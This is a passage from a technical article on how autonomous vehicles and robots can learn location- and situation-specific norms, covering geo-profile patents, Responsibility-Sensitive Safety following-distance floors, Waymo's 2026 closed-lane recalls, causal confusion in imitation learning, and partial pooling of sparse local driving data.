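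The experiment has serious problems. The software counts a neutral reaction as acceptance, so it records no objection when a pedestrian silently steps back onto the curb. The people around the car also haven't agreed to take part. The car may do the opposite of what local drivers do when turning right on red. In New York City, where drivers wait because the law requires it, the car would turn illegally unless something else prevented it.

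*System for personalizing the driving behavior of autonomous driving systems* (Meier, 2020), a Bosch patent, describes a much simpler exchange. The car sends a server its current action and location, receives a value in return, and adjusts its braking, acceleration or steering accordingly.

*Geofenced AI controlled vehicle dynamics* (2025), a patent filed in 2023 as a continuation of a 2019 application, calls the stored settings a "geo-profile". The patent sorts regions into categories that can range from "sedate" to "hyper-aggressive". In an aggressive region, an automated car follows more closely and changes lanes more assertively. The profile can also change an ordinary car's suspension and throttle response, but these settings reflect the driver's taste more than social norms.

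The geo-profile patent requires the software to check that the car has the equipment a profile controls, but its claims, which define the protected invention, include no safety limit. Where no profile exists, the car stays in its normal mode or its current one. If it stays in its current mode after leaving a region with an aggressive profile, it will keep driving with the aggressive settings, so returning to a cautious default would be safer.

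### A floor under the following distance

A safety floor is a limit that holds in every context, whatever the learned norm says. Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), a set of formulas that Mobileye researchers published in 2017, provides one for following distance. It assumes a bad case. The vehicle ahead brakes as hard as it can, and the car behind first speeds up for a moment before it reacts and brakes. The minimum distance is the one at which the two just avoid touching:

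d = vᵣρ + ½aρ² + (vᵣ + aρ)² / 2b₁ − v_f² / 2b₂

If the result is negative, the minimum is zero. The parameters are:

- vᵣ, the speed of the car behind, and v_f, the speed of the vehicle ahead
- ρ, the response time of the car behind
- a, the most it might accelerate during that time
- b₁, the least it will brake afterward
- b₂, the most the vehicle ahead might brake

For illustration, suppose both vehicles travel at 20 m/s (about 45 mph), the response time is 0.5 seconds, a is 2 m/s² and b₂ is 8 m/s². Suppose also that one region's setting assumes the automated car brakes gently (b₁ = 4 m/s²) and another's assumes it brakes more firmly (b₁ = 6 m/s²).

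| | Gentle braking | Firm braking |
|---|---|---|
| Distance covered before the car reacts | 10.25 m | 10.25 m |
| Distance covered while it brakes | 55.13 m | 36.75 m |
| Minus the stopping distance of the vehicle ahead | 25.00 m | 25.00 m |
| Minimum following distance | 40.38 m | 22.00 m |

Raising b₁ to 7 m/s² would nearly halve the minimum following distance, to under 17 meters, which would no longer restrain a car in a city where tailgating is common. If the company that builds the profiles could also set b₁, it could bring the minimum below most local following distances.

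None of these parameters is really a matter of custom. The response time is a property of the car that its maker can measure. b₁ is a braking rate the car must be able to achieve, which depends on its tires, its brakes and the road surface, while b₂ depends on what other vehicles can physically do. The RSS proposal calls for regulators to determine the values and allows different ones for wet or icy roads. It would be sensible for regulators to approve the floor, for the manufacturer to prove that the car can meet it, and for the profile only to add distance.

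The car then keeps whichever is larger, the local distance or the floor. Suppose drivers follow at 30 meters in a quiet town and at 18 meters in a busy city. With a floor of 22 meters, the car keeps 30 in the town and 22 in the city. With an overly cautious floor of about 40 meters, it keeps 40 in both, and the profile has no effect. Other drivers will also move into a 40-meter gap, and the car will have to drop back each time.

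### Profiles that set reward coefficients

Storing a neural network for every maneuver on every road segment takes a lot of space. A profile can be much smaller if all regions share one reward-conditioned policy, which takes the coefficients of its reward function as an input. During training, software draws new coefficients for each simulated trip, gives them to the policy and uses them to calculate its reward. The policy learns a range of driving styles that the coefficients select between. Each region's profile then needs only a few numbers, similar to the row of weights that a contextual reward function assigns to each town.

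Suppose a car is waiting to merge. Waiting for the next gap would delay it by 4 seconds, and merging now would force the car behind to brake at 1.5 m/s². Every region's profile sets a penalty of 1 per second of delay, but the penalty for making others brake varies by region.

| Penalty per m/s² of braking by others | Merge now | Wait | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 (considerate region) | −6 | −4 | Wait |
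| 2 (assertive region) | −3 | −4 | Merge |

Engineers can find a region's coefficients by simulating the policy with many candidate values and keeping those that produce gaps, speeds and merges closest to local records. As with other rewards inferred from behavior alone, the coefficients may no longer fit if conditions change.

The designer should also decide which coefficients a profile may change. A profile could reasonably change the penalty for making others brake, but not the penalties for collisions or running red lights. Since enough saved time can outweigh any penalty in a weighted sum, the following-distance limit has to be enforced outside the policy, by blocking any action that violates it. The coefficients should stay within the range used in training, because a policy's behavior outside that range is hard to predict.

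### Behavior at the fence

A profile changes at a line on a map, while driving customs usually change gradually. Suppose a car traveling at 20 meters per second crosses from a region where the profile sets a following distance of 25 meters into one where it sets 45. The car suddenly needs 20 more meters, and if it brakes at once to open the gap, the driver behind will see no reason for the braking.

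The car can instead change the setting gradually. If it does so over 400 meters, or about 20 seconds, it only has to drive about 1 meter per second slower than the vehicle ahead. Cudak and colleagues have a car request the profiles of all regions within, for example, fifty miles, so the next one is ready before the car arrives. This avoids a download delay, but a profile that takes effect all at once still changes the setting abruptly.

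Gradual changes don't remove every jump, because some decisions are all-or-nothing. In the merging example, the car waits when the penalty for making others brake is above about 2.67 and merges when it is below, so its choice will flip at some point in the transition. Averaging the planned paths of two policies would be worse. If one policy passes a parked van on the left and the other waits behind it, the average path may hit the van's rear corner. Engineers should therefore blend the coefficients and let one policy compute the path.

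The legal part of a profile has to change exactly at the jurisdiction's border, even if the driving style changes over several hundred meters, because a right turn on red is either legal or illegal at a given intersection. When the car's position is uncertain, the car can follow the stricter of the two laws.

The hardest case is a street that forms the border between two regions. Suppose the border runs down the middle, and drivers yield to pedestrians 9 times in 10 on one side and 2 times in 10 on the other. A car that moves over to pass a parked van enters the other region for a few seconds. A position error of a few meters has the same effect, and the car may switch back and forth between profiles.

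Pedestrians are in more danger on this street than on one deep inside either region. Someone who steps off the curb in front of a car that yields may reasonably expect cars in the far lane to yield too, but those cars follow the other profile and mostly drive on. If the boundary also separates a rich neighborhood from a poor one, the difference is a question of fairness as well as safety.

Engineers can avoid most of this by assigning the whole street to one region and placing the boundary where cars and pedestrians seldom interact, such as a bridge. They can also stop the switching by having the car keep its old profile until it is, say, 100 meters inside the new region. The profile that yields more often should apply on the whole street, because an unexpected stop is usually less dangerous than an unexpected failure to stop. A database like Mobileye's, with a separate model for each road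 segment, would need such measures almost everywhere because it has boundaries all over the city.

### Closed lanes, floods and police officers

A stored profile describes what usually happens at a place, so it can't include a lane closure that began an hour ago. Waymo's 2026 recalls show how hard such temporary conditions are to handle, even for a company with a large fleet and detailed maps. The recall documents don't attribute the incidents to regional profiles, but a car with a perfect profile of local driving would have faced the same situations.

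In April, six Waymo cars in Phoenix drove past ramp-closure signs into freeway construction zones, according to *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), a filing with the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration. The zones had been planned in advance, so a map could have included them. On May 18, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into closed lanes. According to the filing, the software may have failed to recognize the construction zone, given too much priority to avoiding other hazards, or both. A better map would help only with the first problem.

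Waymo updated the software, added measures to keep cars out of planned construction zones, and began returning to freeways on June 25. But eight more closed-lane incidents followed between October 1 and November 6. On November 6, the company made another update to reduce the cars' exposure to closed lanes. Within days, three cars entered lanes marked with cones, according to the recall notice quoted in *Waymo Is Having Difficulty Controlling Its Vehicles* (Wilkins, 2026).

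Rivers (2026), in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*, dates those three entries to November 9. According to the Associated Press' *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways* (2026), the California Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) described three cars entering a closure on Route 101 on November 5. These may be separate events, or one of the dates may be wrong. An entry on November 5 would not be evidence that the November 6 update failed.

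On November 11 the DMV barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways, citing an "imminent hazard to public safety" from repeated entries into active construction zones (Paoletto, *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning*, 2026). Waymo then stopped freeway driving in its other markets. On November 19 it filed a recall of 4,488 vehicles over closed freeway lanes. The company reported no collisions or injuries from these events and was still working on a remedy, according to Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026).

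The ban addresses a problem with how the cars drive by limiting their service area. It keeps them out of closed freeway lanes whatever the cause of the errors, but it also prevents all the freeway trips that would have gone well.

A second recall filed the same day concerned intersections where police or other emergency personnel direct traffic by hand. It followed a collision in which a Waymo car was following an officer's directions when something temporarily blocked its view of the officer. Waymo had finished updating its software for this on November 6. The case shows that a car has to remember a gesture as well as see and understand it. If an officer has told the car to wait, it has to keep waiting when a truck blocks its view of the officer, even if the traffic light is green.

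Police can also create a rule that has no fixed location. In *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis*, Hogan describes the rolling roadblock, in which patrol cars weave slowly across all lanes of a freeway to hold back traffic behind them. One Waymo car tried to pass such a roadblock in California. Hogan hadn't heard of the practice before moving to the state, but slowed down on first seeing one because an officer weaving with lights on clearly didn't want anyone to pass. A profile could record that Californian police use rolling roadblocks, which would help the car interpret one, but it couldn't record where the next one will be.

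Other temporary conditions last from seconds to hours. On April 20, an empty Waymo car reached an impassable flooded stretch of a 40 mph road, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026). A school bus with flashing red lights changes the rule for everyone behind it for perhaps half a minute. NHTSA is investigating whether a Waymo update failed to stop its cars from passing such buses. Most of the violations came after the update, according to Claims Journal.

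How a car can learn of a condition depends on how early someone knows about it. Road agencies can publish planned closures for the map days ahead. Other cars can report a flood within minutes if they share data. The car has to recognize an officer's raised hand on the spot. In each case, current evidence has to outrank the stored profile. An officer's directions come first, then cones and temporary signs, then the permanent rules, and local driving style last. The safety floor applies throughout, so a car should still avoid hitting a pedestrian when an officer waves it forward.

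It is less clear which rule takes priority when an instruction conflicts with the limits of a service area. Hogan asks what a robotaxi should do if a police detour leads onto a highway where it isn't allowed. Obeying the officer would violate the operating limit, while stopping could block the detour for everyone behind. The car could call a remote operator, but the operator would need to answer within seconds and have permission to make an exception.

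## Choosing which variables count as context

A car's maps, clock and cameras can supply hundreds of candidate context variables, from the town and the weather to the price of nearby houses. Every added variable leaves less data for each context, and some variables that predict behavior well in recorded driving cause the car to make mistakes on the road. A designer can reasonably include a variable if it meets four conditions, and each example below fails one of them.

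1. The expected behavior differs with the variable even when the model already has the other inputs. The name of a street usually fails if the model knows the speed limit, the number of lanes and the crosswalks, because drivers respond to those and not to the name.
2. The agent can observe the variable reliably when it acts. An engineer can label old recordings of a library with "party" by checking the events calendar, but the label is useless to a robot that has no access to the calendar.
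3. The relation between the variable and the behavior will hold after deployment. If a company recorded one town only during a festival, the town's name will predict crawling traffic, which ends with the festival.
4. The designer can justify the difference to the people it affects. House prices may predict how often drivers yield, but few pedestrians would accept that a car yields to them less because their homes are cheap.

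Recorded data can show whether behavior differs with a variable, but it is an ethical question whether the difference is fair. That question is hardest for variables that correlate with race or income.

### Measuring whether a variable matters

To check whether behavior differs with a variable v, an engineer can estimate the conditional mutual information between v and the action a, given the state s and the other context variables x:

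I(a; v | s, x) = average of ln [p(a|s,x,v) / p(a|s,x)]

The average covers all situations and actions, weighted by how often they occur. The ratio compares the probability of the person's action when v is an input with its probability when v is left out. If v adds nothing, the two probabilities are equal and the result is zero.

In the earlier example, drivers yield 9 times in 10 in one town and 2 times in 10 in the other, and a pooled model predicts 55% in both. With equal data from each town, the mutual information between the town and the choice to yield is about 0.28 nats. The maximum for a choice between two actions is ln 2, or about 0.69 nats.

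But the towns may differ only in their streets. Suppose drivers everywhere yield 95% of the time at marked crosswalks and 15% of the time elsewhere. If 15 in 16 of the first town's records come from marked crosswalks, compared with 1 in 16 of the second's, the overall rates are 90% and 20%. If a model already takes crosswalk marking as an input, the town adds no information about yielding, so its conditional mutual information with yielding is zero.

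Because engineers don't know the true probabilities, they fit one model with v and one without, and compare the average log-probability that each assigns to demonstrations left out of training. The gain from adding v estimates the conditional mutual information if both models fit well. A useless variable tends to produce a gain of zero, or slightly less if the model that includes it has fitted some noise.

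Whether a variable appears to help depends on which demonstrations the engineer holds out for testing. If they are chosen at random, the same street on the same afternoon can supply both training and test data, so almost any variable that identifies the street will seem to help. Holding out whole days, or whole streets if the model has to work on new ones, gives a more reliable test of whether it does.

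The average can also hide a variable that matters a lot in rare situations. If 1 decision in 500 is a right turn on red, and conditioning on the city raises the log-probability of those decisions by 0.5, the average gain is only 0.001. It is better to run the test on the decisions the norm concerns.

### Why a predictive variable can mislead

A variable can pass this test even though nobody responds to it. *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) gives the example of a network that learns to drive from images of the road and the dashboard, which has a light that comes on when the driver brakes. The network learns to brake when the light is on, and since it never starts to brake by itself, it drives badly. A network that can't see the dashboard learns to brake for pedestrians instead.

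The mistake barely shows in recorded data. If a stop lasts three seconds and the camera takes ten frames per second, the driver is braking in 30 frames, and the light is already on in about 29 of them. A network that copies the light is wrong only in the first frame of each stop, when it needs to start braking.

De Haan and colleagues call such errors causal misidentification (later papers mostly use the term causal confusion). Their best evidence from driving is an earlier experiment in the video game Grand Theft Auto V, which compared two networks with the same architecture, only one of which also received the car's past path.

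| Input | Held-out prediction error (perplexity) | Distance | Interventions | Collisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| With past path | 0.83 | 145 | 2.9 | 6.5 |
| Without past path | 0.99 | 269 | 1.3 | 3.4 |

The extra input improved the held-out fit, so it would have passed the statistical test, but the car drove worse by every other measure. The collision counts varied a lot, with a standard deviation of 5.7 for the first network, so the size of the effect is uncertain. But De Haan and colleagues found the same pattern in the video game Pong. A network given its own previous move, as a number in the corner of the screen, predicted held-out moves better but scored fewer points.

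A place or an hour can mislead a car if it stands in for a hidden cause, much as the brake light does. The brake light isn't a context variable as defined here, because the car's own action changes it. *Learning Optimal and Sample-Efficient Decision Policies with Guarantees* (2026) points out that the hidden cause in the brake-light example is the hazard on the road, which makes the driver brake and so turns on the light. On a street with a school, the hidden cause may be children, who happen to be there at 3 p.m. The brake light misleads a car as soon as it drives by itself, but the hour does so only when the children's schedule changes, such as during a holiday, so that error can go unnoticed for months.

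Household robots face the same problem. *CIVIL* (2025) describes a robot that learns to make coffee in a kitchen where a bowl is always next to the cup. The robot may learn to find the cup by looking for the bowl, which fails if somebody moves the bowl.

### Finding what people respond to

The most direct way to find out whether people respond to a variable is to change it and leave everything else the same. If someone switched the brake light on by hand, the driver wouldn't brake. De Haan and colleagues turn this idea into an algorithm:

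1. They train one network on many subsets of the inputs, by hiding a random subset in each training example.
2. They run the network with different subsets hidden and record the reward.
3. They fit a linear regression that estimates how much each input adds to the reward, and keep the inputs that help.

In two simple control tasks, the algorithm found the right inputs within tens of trial runs. Another version asks an expert what to do in states where different subsets of the inputs lead to different actions. This version worked in the control tasks but not in the video games.

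The regression is necessary because even twenty variables have about a million subsets, and images have far more. *Improving Generalization Ability of Robotic Imitation Learning by Resolving Causal Confusion* (2025) works with encoded images of 153,600 numbers each, so its network instead learns during training which of them to use. A designer choosing among twenty named context variables has an easier task. The harder part is defining the reward, because a norm has no equivalent of a game's score. Testing whether a school zone matters by sending a car through one at full speed would be dangerous, so the trials have to take place in a simulator or as questions to people.

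Other methods use different evidence. *GABRIL* (2025) uses records of where human demonstrators looked, on the assumption that people look at what they respond to. *Initial State Interventions for Deconfounded Imitation Learning* (2023) varies the starting state and hides inputs that appear misleading, without consulting an expert. *Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories* (2020) deals only with networks that repeat their previous action, and needs nothing but recorded data. None of these methods is designed to choose among places and times of day.

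Giving a model another input can make its task harder to learn. In *Deploying Embodied Model with Online Residual Imitation* (Guo, Dong and colleagues, 2026), a small network learns to correct a large robot model from the difference between a human operator's action and the model's. The paper proves that if the small network also receives the large model's action as input, learning the correction is equivalent to learning the operator's whole action from scratch, however much data there is. A small network can't learn the whole action well from few examples, so the remedy is to leave that input out.

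The same paper describes causal confusion as a continuing hazard. It also mentions one earlier study that attributes the problem to covariate shift instead, in which a car's small errors lead it into situations that the demonstrations don't cover. Under either explanation, an engineer should let the model act, at least in simulation, before trusting a variable that improves the held-out fit.

### A label and what it stands for

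The label "school zone, 3 p.m." mainly stands for children near the road. A model that receives only the label will slow down on an empty street during the holidays. Adding a school calendar would account for holidays, but not for a snow day or a Saturday football match. A model that responds to children handles all of these cases, and it will probably also work in a town where school ends at 1 p.m.

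The label is still useful when the car can't see the cause. Suppose there are children near the road 60% of the time at 3 p.m. on school days and 2% of the time on Sunday mornings. The car detects them 70% of the time, because parked vans hide the rest, and it never raises a false alarm. If it detects nobody on a school day, the probability that children are there anyway is

0.6 × 0.3 / (0.6 × 0.3 + 0.4) = 31%

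On a Sunday morning, the same calculation gives 0.6%. The car should therefore use both inputs, the label to estimate how likely it is that children are there and the camera to update that estimate. With a perfect detector, the label would add nothing about the children, so its value depends on how good the sensors are.

A label such as the time or the city is also better when the rule is defined by it. If a sign sets a lower speed limit from 2 to 4 p.m., the limit applies whether or not children are present. New York City's ban on turning right on red applies at intersections that look just like those in other cities, so a model that replaced the city with features visible on camera would miss the ban.

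### Context that only the agent knows

Sometimes the agent knows the relevant context but the people around it don't. Someone who takes a call during a meeting seems rude until the others learn that their sick parent was calling. *Robust Norm Emergence by Revealing and Reasoning about Context* (Ajmeri, Guo and colleagues, 2018) studies this with Poros, a framework for software agents that explain themselves when they break a norm.

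In the simulation, up to 1,000 agents move among homes, parties, meetings, a library and an emergency room, and decide whether to answer their owners' phone calls. The norms for places are to ignore calls in the library and in meetings and to answer them elsewhere. The norms for callers are to always answer family, friends and coworkers, and to answer strangers only if the call is urgent. An urgent call from a relative during a meeting therefore puts two norms in conflict. A Poros agent tells the people nearby who is calling and how urgent the call is, and they judge whether they would have answered.

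Ajmeri and colleagues measured how often agents saw each other's behavior as complying with the norms. The rate was about 52% for agents with fixed rules, 61% to 64% for agents that learned only from approval and disapproval, and 82% to 83% for Poros agents. Poros agents had a smaller advantage in a society of very considerate agents, at 48% compared with 41%, because the considerate agents ignored calls they should have answered.

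The simulation assumes that people accept a good reason. When a Poros agent answers a call in the library, a neighbor who would have answered the same call gets the highest payoff, and if the agent ignores the call, that neighbor gets the lowest. Real library users might still mind the noise. Poros agents also always reveal the context, so everyone at the meeting learns about the sick parent. Ajmeri and colleagues acknowledge this privacy problem and leave selective disclosure to future work.

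Unrevealed context also causes the hidden-context problem described earlier. A model trained on meetings without data on how urgent the phone calls were will learn that answering is sometimes fine, but it won't learn when. A robot with a reason to break a norm, such as one hurrying down a hospital corridor with blood for surgery, could announce that reason. This would help people accept the behavior and give other robots the missing variable.

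### How fine the context should be

Each added context variable multiplies the number of possible combinations. Fifty cities, 24 hours and 10 types of venue make 12,000 combinations. A dataset of 600,000 demonstrations would average 50 per combination, although in practice a few busy combinations would have most of the data.

Whether 50 are enough depends on how much the contexts differ. Suppose drivers yield 60% of the time on one street and 50% on another. A pooled estimate of 55% is off by 5 points on both streets, while separate estimates have more random error because each uses half the data. The table shows the typical (root-mean-square) error of each approach.

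| Records per street | Separate estimates | Pooled estimate |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 16 points | 12 points |
| 49 | 7 points | 7 points |
| 400 | 2.5 points | 5.3 points |

Separate estimates become better than a pooled estimate at about 49 records per street. If the streets differed by 5 points instead of 10, they would need about four times as many records. Partial pooling avoids having to choose between fully separate and fully pooled estimates, but a designer still has to decide which contexts the model distinguishes.

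The designer also has to decide where to draw the boundaries between places. In a neighborhood of four blocks with equal amounts of data from each, for example, drivers might yield 90% of the time in the northwest block, 70% in the southwest, 30% in the northeast and 10% in the southeast.

| Zones | Measured yielding rates | Rate applied to the southeast block |
|---|---|---|
| One zone | 50% | 50% |
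| North and south | 60% and 40% | 40% |
| West and east | 80% and 20% | 20% |
| Four blocks | 90%, 70%, 30% and 10% | 10% |

The drivers behave the same way in every row, but the learned norm for the southeast block ranges from 10% to 50% depending on where the boundaries are drawn. Geographers call this the modifiable areal unit problem. The smallest zones aren't always the best choice, since they have the least data. A designer can at least compute the norm under several sets of boundaries. If the results differ a lot, it is worth looking for a street feature that explains the difference, such as crosswalks or road width, and using that as the context variable instead.

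### Does the place or the situation matter more?

Psychologists have asked people in many countries how appropriate everyday behaviors are in different situations. The method dates back at least to 1974, when Price and Bouffard had American college students rate 15 behaviors in 15 situations (recounted in Eriksson, 2023). Gelfand, Raver and colleagues (2011), in *Differences between tight and loose cultures*, extended it to 33 nations. Their 6,823 participants rated 12 behaviors, such as singing, arguing and eating, in 15 settings, including a bank, a funeral and a party (Catt, 2011, *Study rates 'tight, 'loose' scenarios in 33 countries*). Gelfand and colleagues found that some cultures are "tight", with many strong norms and little tolerance for breaking them, while others are "loose".

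For *Everyday norms have become more permissive over time and vary across cultures* (2025), Eriksson, Strimling and colleagues surveyed 25,422 people in 90 societies about 15 behaviors in 10 situations. They conclude that norms vary "far more across situations than across societies". According to Mälardalen University's *Global study reveals similarities and differences between everyday norms* (2025), people everywhere consider it inappropriate to listen to music on headphones at a funeral but fine while walking down the street.

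The paper's ratings run from −2.5 (extremely inappropriate) to 2.5 (extremely appropriate), and the worldwide averages for particular behaviors in particular situations range from about −2 to 2. The strongest predictor of differences between societies is how much people value care and liberty over loyalty, authority and purity. Sweden scores highest on this measure and Ethiopia lowest, 3.2 units apart, and each unit is associated with ratings about 0.28 points higher. The predicted gap between the two countries is therefore about 0.9 points, compared with about 4 points between the lowest and highest worldwide averages.

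How much the situation matters also depends on why people object to a behavior. Eriksson and colleagues asked participants what the main problem with each behavior would be, and estimated how much of the variation in each concern depends on the situation rather than on the behavior alone.

| Concern | Share that depends on the situation |
|---|---|
| The behavior is vulgar | 9% |
| The behavior is inconsiderate | 60% |
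| The behavior makes no sense | 79% |

A robot could therefore use nearly the same list of vulgar behaviors everywhere, but it needs information about the situation to judge whether laughing out loud is inconsiderate. The country still matters, because societies that put more weight on care and liberty are more permissive overall but relatively stricter about inconsiderate behavior. A model that only added a constant for each country would miss this relative strictness.

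These studies have limits as evidence for robots. The situations were chosen to be very different, and a survey comparing five kinds of restaurant would find less variation between situations. The participants were mostly young (average age 27), and more than half were students. The surveys didn't cover driving, where country borders matter more because traffic law changes there. The results support giving an indoor robot the type of situation first and the country second, but they don't support that order for a car.

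The surveys also offer some evidence on whether norms stay stable after a model is deployed. In the societies that took part in both studies, about 20 years apart, most ratings changed little. The average rating for crying changed most, rising by 0.56 points overall and going up in every country, while the rating for flirting fell by 0.34. A model of such norms would probably remain usable for years, unlike one that depends on road signs.

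### Choosing by hand, by clustering or by asking people

The simplest way to choose context variables is for a designer to write a list. The designer can check every variable for reliability and fairness before training, and can explain the list to the people affected. However, the list will omit any variable the designer didn't think of. Few designers would think to include whether a guest at a party already has a drink, for example.

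A clustering algorithm can find the contexts. Zhu and colleagues used public GPS traces to divide six cities into zones with similar traffic, in a supplementary experiment with AnyD, the driving model that takes a city label. The algorithm, k-means, places a chosen number of centers, assigns each trace to the nearest one and moves each center to the average of its traces. It repeats the last two steps until little changes. In Miami, it separated the beach from downtown.

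With one zone per city, the average error across the six cities was 1.29 meters. It fell to 1.14 with three zones and rose to 1.16 with ten. Most of the improvement came from three cities, and in Miami the error fell from 1.60 to 1.11.

In the main experiment, however, AnyD with only a city label had an error of 0.95 in Miami, much lower than the 1.60 reported here for a single zone and lower than the result with three. Zhu and colleagues don't explain the discrepancy. The zone experiment therefore suggests that a few zones are better than many, but it doesn't establish that zones improve on AnyD's best result. In Washington, the zones separated downtown from the highways, so they may again reflect the type of road more than local custom. Clusters also have no names, so it is hard to explain to a resident why the car drives differently on the other side of the street.

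The third option, used in calibrated features, is to learn which variables count as context from people's answers. Forsey-Smerek and colleagues gave their network 23 numbers about each scene without marking which two were context. The context variables included the stove's heat and the weight of the load.

Learning from people's answers can also produce causal confusion. The survey *Causal Machine Learning* (2022) describes experiments in which robots learned rewards from people's choices between pairs of behaviors. In all three tasks, the learned rewards relied on the wrong features, even with many comparisons. The earlier study of calibrated features also found that people disagree about how context matters. This disagreement isn't a problem for a robot in one person's kitchen, but a norm for a public street needs answers from many people.

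The main advantage of asking residents is that researchers can cover situations that rarely occur. Driving logs contain few records of an empty street outside a school at 3 p.m. on a school day, or of a crowd of children there at 9 p.m. A researcher can show residents both scenes, along with the ordinary ones of a crowd at 3 p.m. and an empty street at 9 p.m., and ask how fast a car should go in each. If the answers depend only on whether children are present, the car needs a better way to detect children. If residents want cars to slow down at 3 p.m. even when the street looks empty, perhaps because a child could run out from behind a van, the model should include the hour too.

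## Contexts with few or no demonstrations

Researchers can't ask residents about every street at every hour, so many contexts will have few demonstrations or none. If a town has a few records, a model can combine them with data from other towns. If it has none, engineers need another source, such as a map, the written traffic code or the reactions of people nearby. If the norm is still unclear, the machine needs a fallback.

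### Combining a few local records with the general rate

Partial pooling estimates each context from its own data and from all other contexts, with more weight on its own data as they grow. Suppose drivers across many towns yield to pedestrians 80% of the time, and the model gives this general rate the weight of 20 observations. Every new town then starts with the equivalent of 16 yields in 20 encounters, and the estimate is

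(16 + local yields) / (20 + local records)

If an engineer has four records from a new town and the driver yielded in one of them, the estimate is 17/24, or about 0.71. With 100 yields in 400 records, it is 116/420, or about 0.28. The local rate is 25% both times, but it affects the estimate much more with 400 records. Even in a town where drivers yield at the general rate, they yield at most once in four encounters about 3% of the time, so a company that expands to 200 such towns should expect about five to have samples this low by chance.

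The right weight depends on how much towns really differ. If m is the general rate and σ is the standard deviation of the towns' true rates, a common choice is

weight = m(1 − m)/σ² − 1

A weight of 20 fits towns whose rates typically differ from 80% by about 9 percentage points. If they differed by 20 points, the weight would be 3, and one yield in four would give an estimate of 0.49. If they differed by only 3 points, the weight would be about 177, and the same observations would give an estimate of 0.79.

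Engineers can't observe σ directly, because measured rates also vary by chance. Suppose many towns have 50 records each, and their measured rates have a standard deviation of 10.3 points. Chance alone would produce about 5.5 points. Since variances add, the towns' true rates have a standard deviation of √(10.3² − 5.5²), or about 8.7 points, which gives the weight of 20. With only three or four towns, this calculation is too unreliable to use. The formula also assumes independent records, so 400 encounters from one rainy afternoon should count as far fewer.

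The same idea works for reward functions. *Bayesian multitask inverse reinforcement learning* (2011) assumes that each task's reward comes from a shared distribution, which the algorithm estimates from everyone's demonstrations. Once that distribution is fixed, each task's reward depends only on its own demonstrations. In the yielding example, one town's records likewise affect another town's estimate only by changing the 16 and the 20.

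Levels can also be nested, so that a street's estimate draws on its town's and the town's on its country's. Suppose drivers on one street yield in three of four encounters, in the town with the estimate of 0.28. With a weight of 20, pooling the street directly with the general rate gives 19/24, or 0.79, while pooling it with the town's rate gives about 0.36. A street in that town with no records gets 0.28 instead of the general rate of 0.80. Each level needs its own weight, because streets within a town may differ more than towns do. A full model estimates all the levels together.

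### When pooling hides a local custom

If drivers in the new town really yield 25% of the time, the estimate won't fall to 50% until there are about 24 records. Collecting them may take a day at a busy crossing but months on a quiet road. While the estimate is too high, a car that uses it to set its own behavior will merely yield more often than local drivers do, but a car that uses it to predict other drivers may pull out in front of someone who doesn't yield.

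Unusual customs are the hardest to detect. Suppose only 1% of drivers elsewhere make the Pittsburgh left, and an engineer in Pittsburgh sees 3 of 10 drivers do it. If the general rate counts as 20 observations, the estimate for Pittsburgh is only 11%.

A model can adapt faster if it allows for more than one kind of town. Suppose 95% of towns have a yielding rate of 80% and the other 5% have a rate of 25%. Observing one yield in four encounters raises the probability that a new town is of the rarer kind from 5% to 46%, and observing two in eight raises it to 93%. After those eight encounters, the estimated yielding rate is about 29%, compared with 64% under the original formula. This approach requires knowing in advance that the rarer kind of town exists.

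Engineers should give the model known legal differences as inputs instead of relying on it to infer them from demonstrations. For example, even a million demonstrations of legal turns on red in other cities don't show whether those turns are legal in New York City.

### What neural driving models share between cities

A neural network has no explicit weight like the 20 above. AnyD, the driving model that takes a city label, shares all its parameters across its eleven cities except the 512 numbers in each city's embedding. Its behavior in a city with little data therefore comes mostly from what it learned in other cities.

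Zhu and colleagues list Mountain View, Palo Alto, Phoenix and Singapore as cities with less data, and call Austin's dataset small. The table shows the average error in meters for each of these cities.

| City | Same planner without location | AnyD | AnyD with unlabeled video | AnyD, federated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mountain View | 1.41 | 1.40 | 1.23 | 1.12 |
| Palo Alto | 1.39 | 1.31 | 1.24 | 1.54 |
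| Austin | 1.38 | 1.16 | 1.19 | 1.50 |
| Phoenix | 1.08 | 0.98 | 0.84 | 0.62 |
| Singapore | 1.10 | 1.03 | 0.94 | 0.82 |
| All eleven cities | 1.16 | 1.05 | 0.97 | 0.98 |

Adding location barely helped in Mountain View, and the error at the last of the five predicted positions rose from 2.69 to 2.80 meters. Unlabeled video helped much more. Zhu and colleagues collected YouTube driving videos tagged with the city, had three copies of the trained model predict a path for each frame, and discarded the frames where the copies disagreed. They then continued training on the remaining predictions and the original data. SelfD, which doesn't use location, reached 1.29 in Mountain View with the same videos. Much of the improvement therefore doesn't depend on location.

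The network probably learns more from the videos about what a city looks like than about its norms. The paths treated as correct in training are the model's own predictions, so they will mostly leave out any local custom the model hasn't learned.

In the federated version, each city trains a copy of the network on its own recordings and sends only the updated parameters to a server, which combines them. The recordings and the city's embedding stay local. This version did better on average than central training, and much better in Phoenix, but clearly worse in Austin and Palo Alto, so a shortage of data can't be the whole explanation. Every city makes the same number of updates per round, which may give small cities more influence than in central training. Whether that improves or worsens the results depends on how representative the small datasets are. Austin's dataset has little variety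 but widely varying speeds, and Zhu and colleagues warn that the evaluation there is also less reliable.

A larger network does not solve the problem either. Increasing AnyD's attention heads from one to three lowered the error by 0.11 meters in cities with more than 10,000 frames but by only 0.05 meters in the others. With five heads, the error in those other cities rose back to about its one-head level, probably because the network had begun to memorize their few examples.

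Sharing does preserve a model's performance in the cities it was first trained on. Zhu and colleagues added data from Guangzhou, China, and continued training on all twelve cities. In the original cities, AnyD's error stayed about the same, while the error of BEV Planner, a baseline that doesn't use location, rose from 1.24 to 1.33. In Guangzhou, AnyD's error was 0.84, only slightly lower than BEV Planner's 0.87.

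Data from another place are most useful when people drive similarly in both. *Dash2Sim* (2026) builds driving scenes from dashcam videos of road work. A planner trained only on scenes from Los Angeles improved in most of 17 test cities, including some it had never been trained on. Cones and lane closures presumably call for similar driving in all of them.

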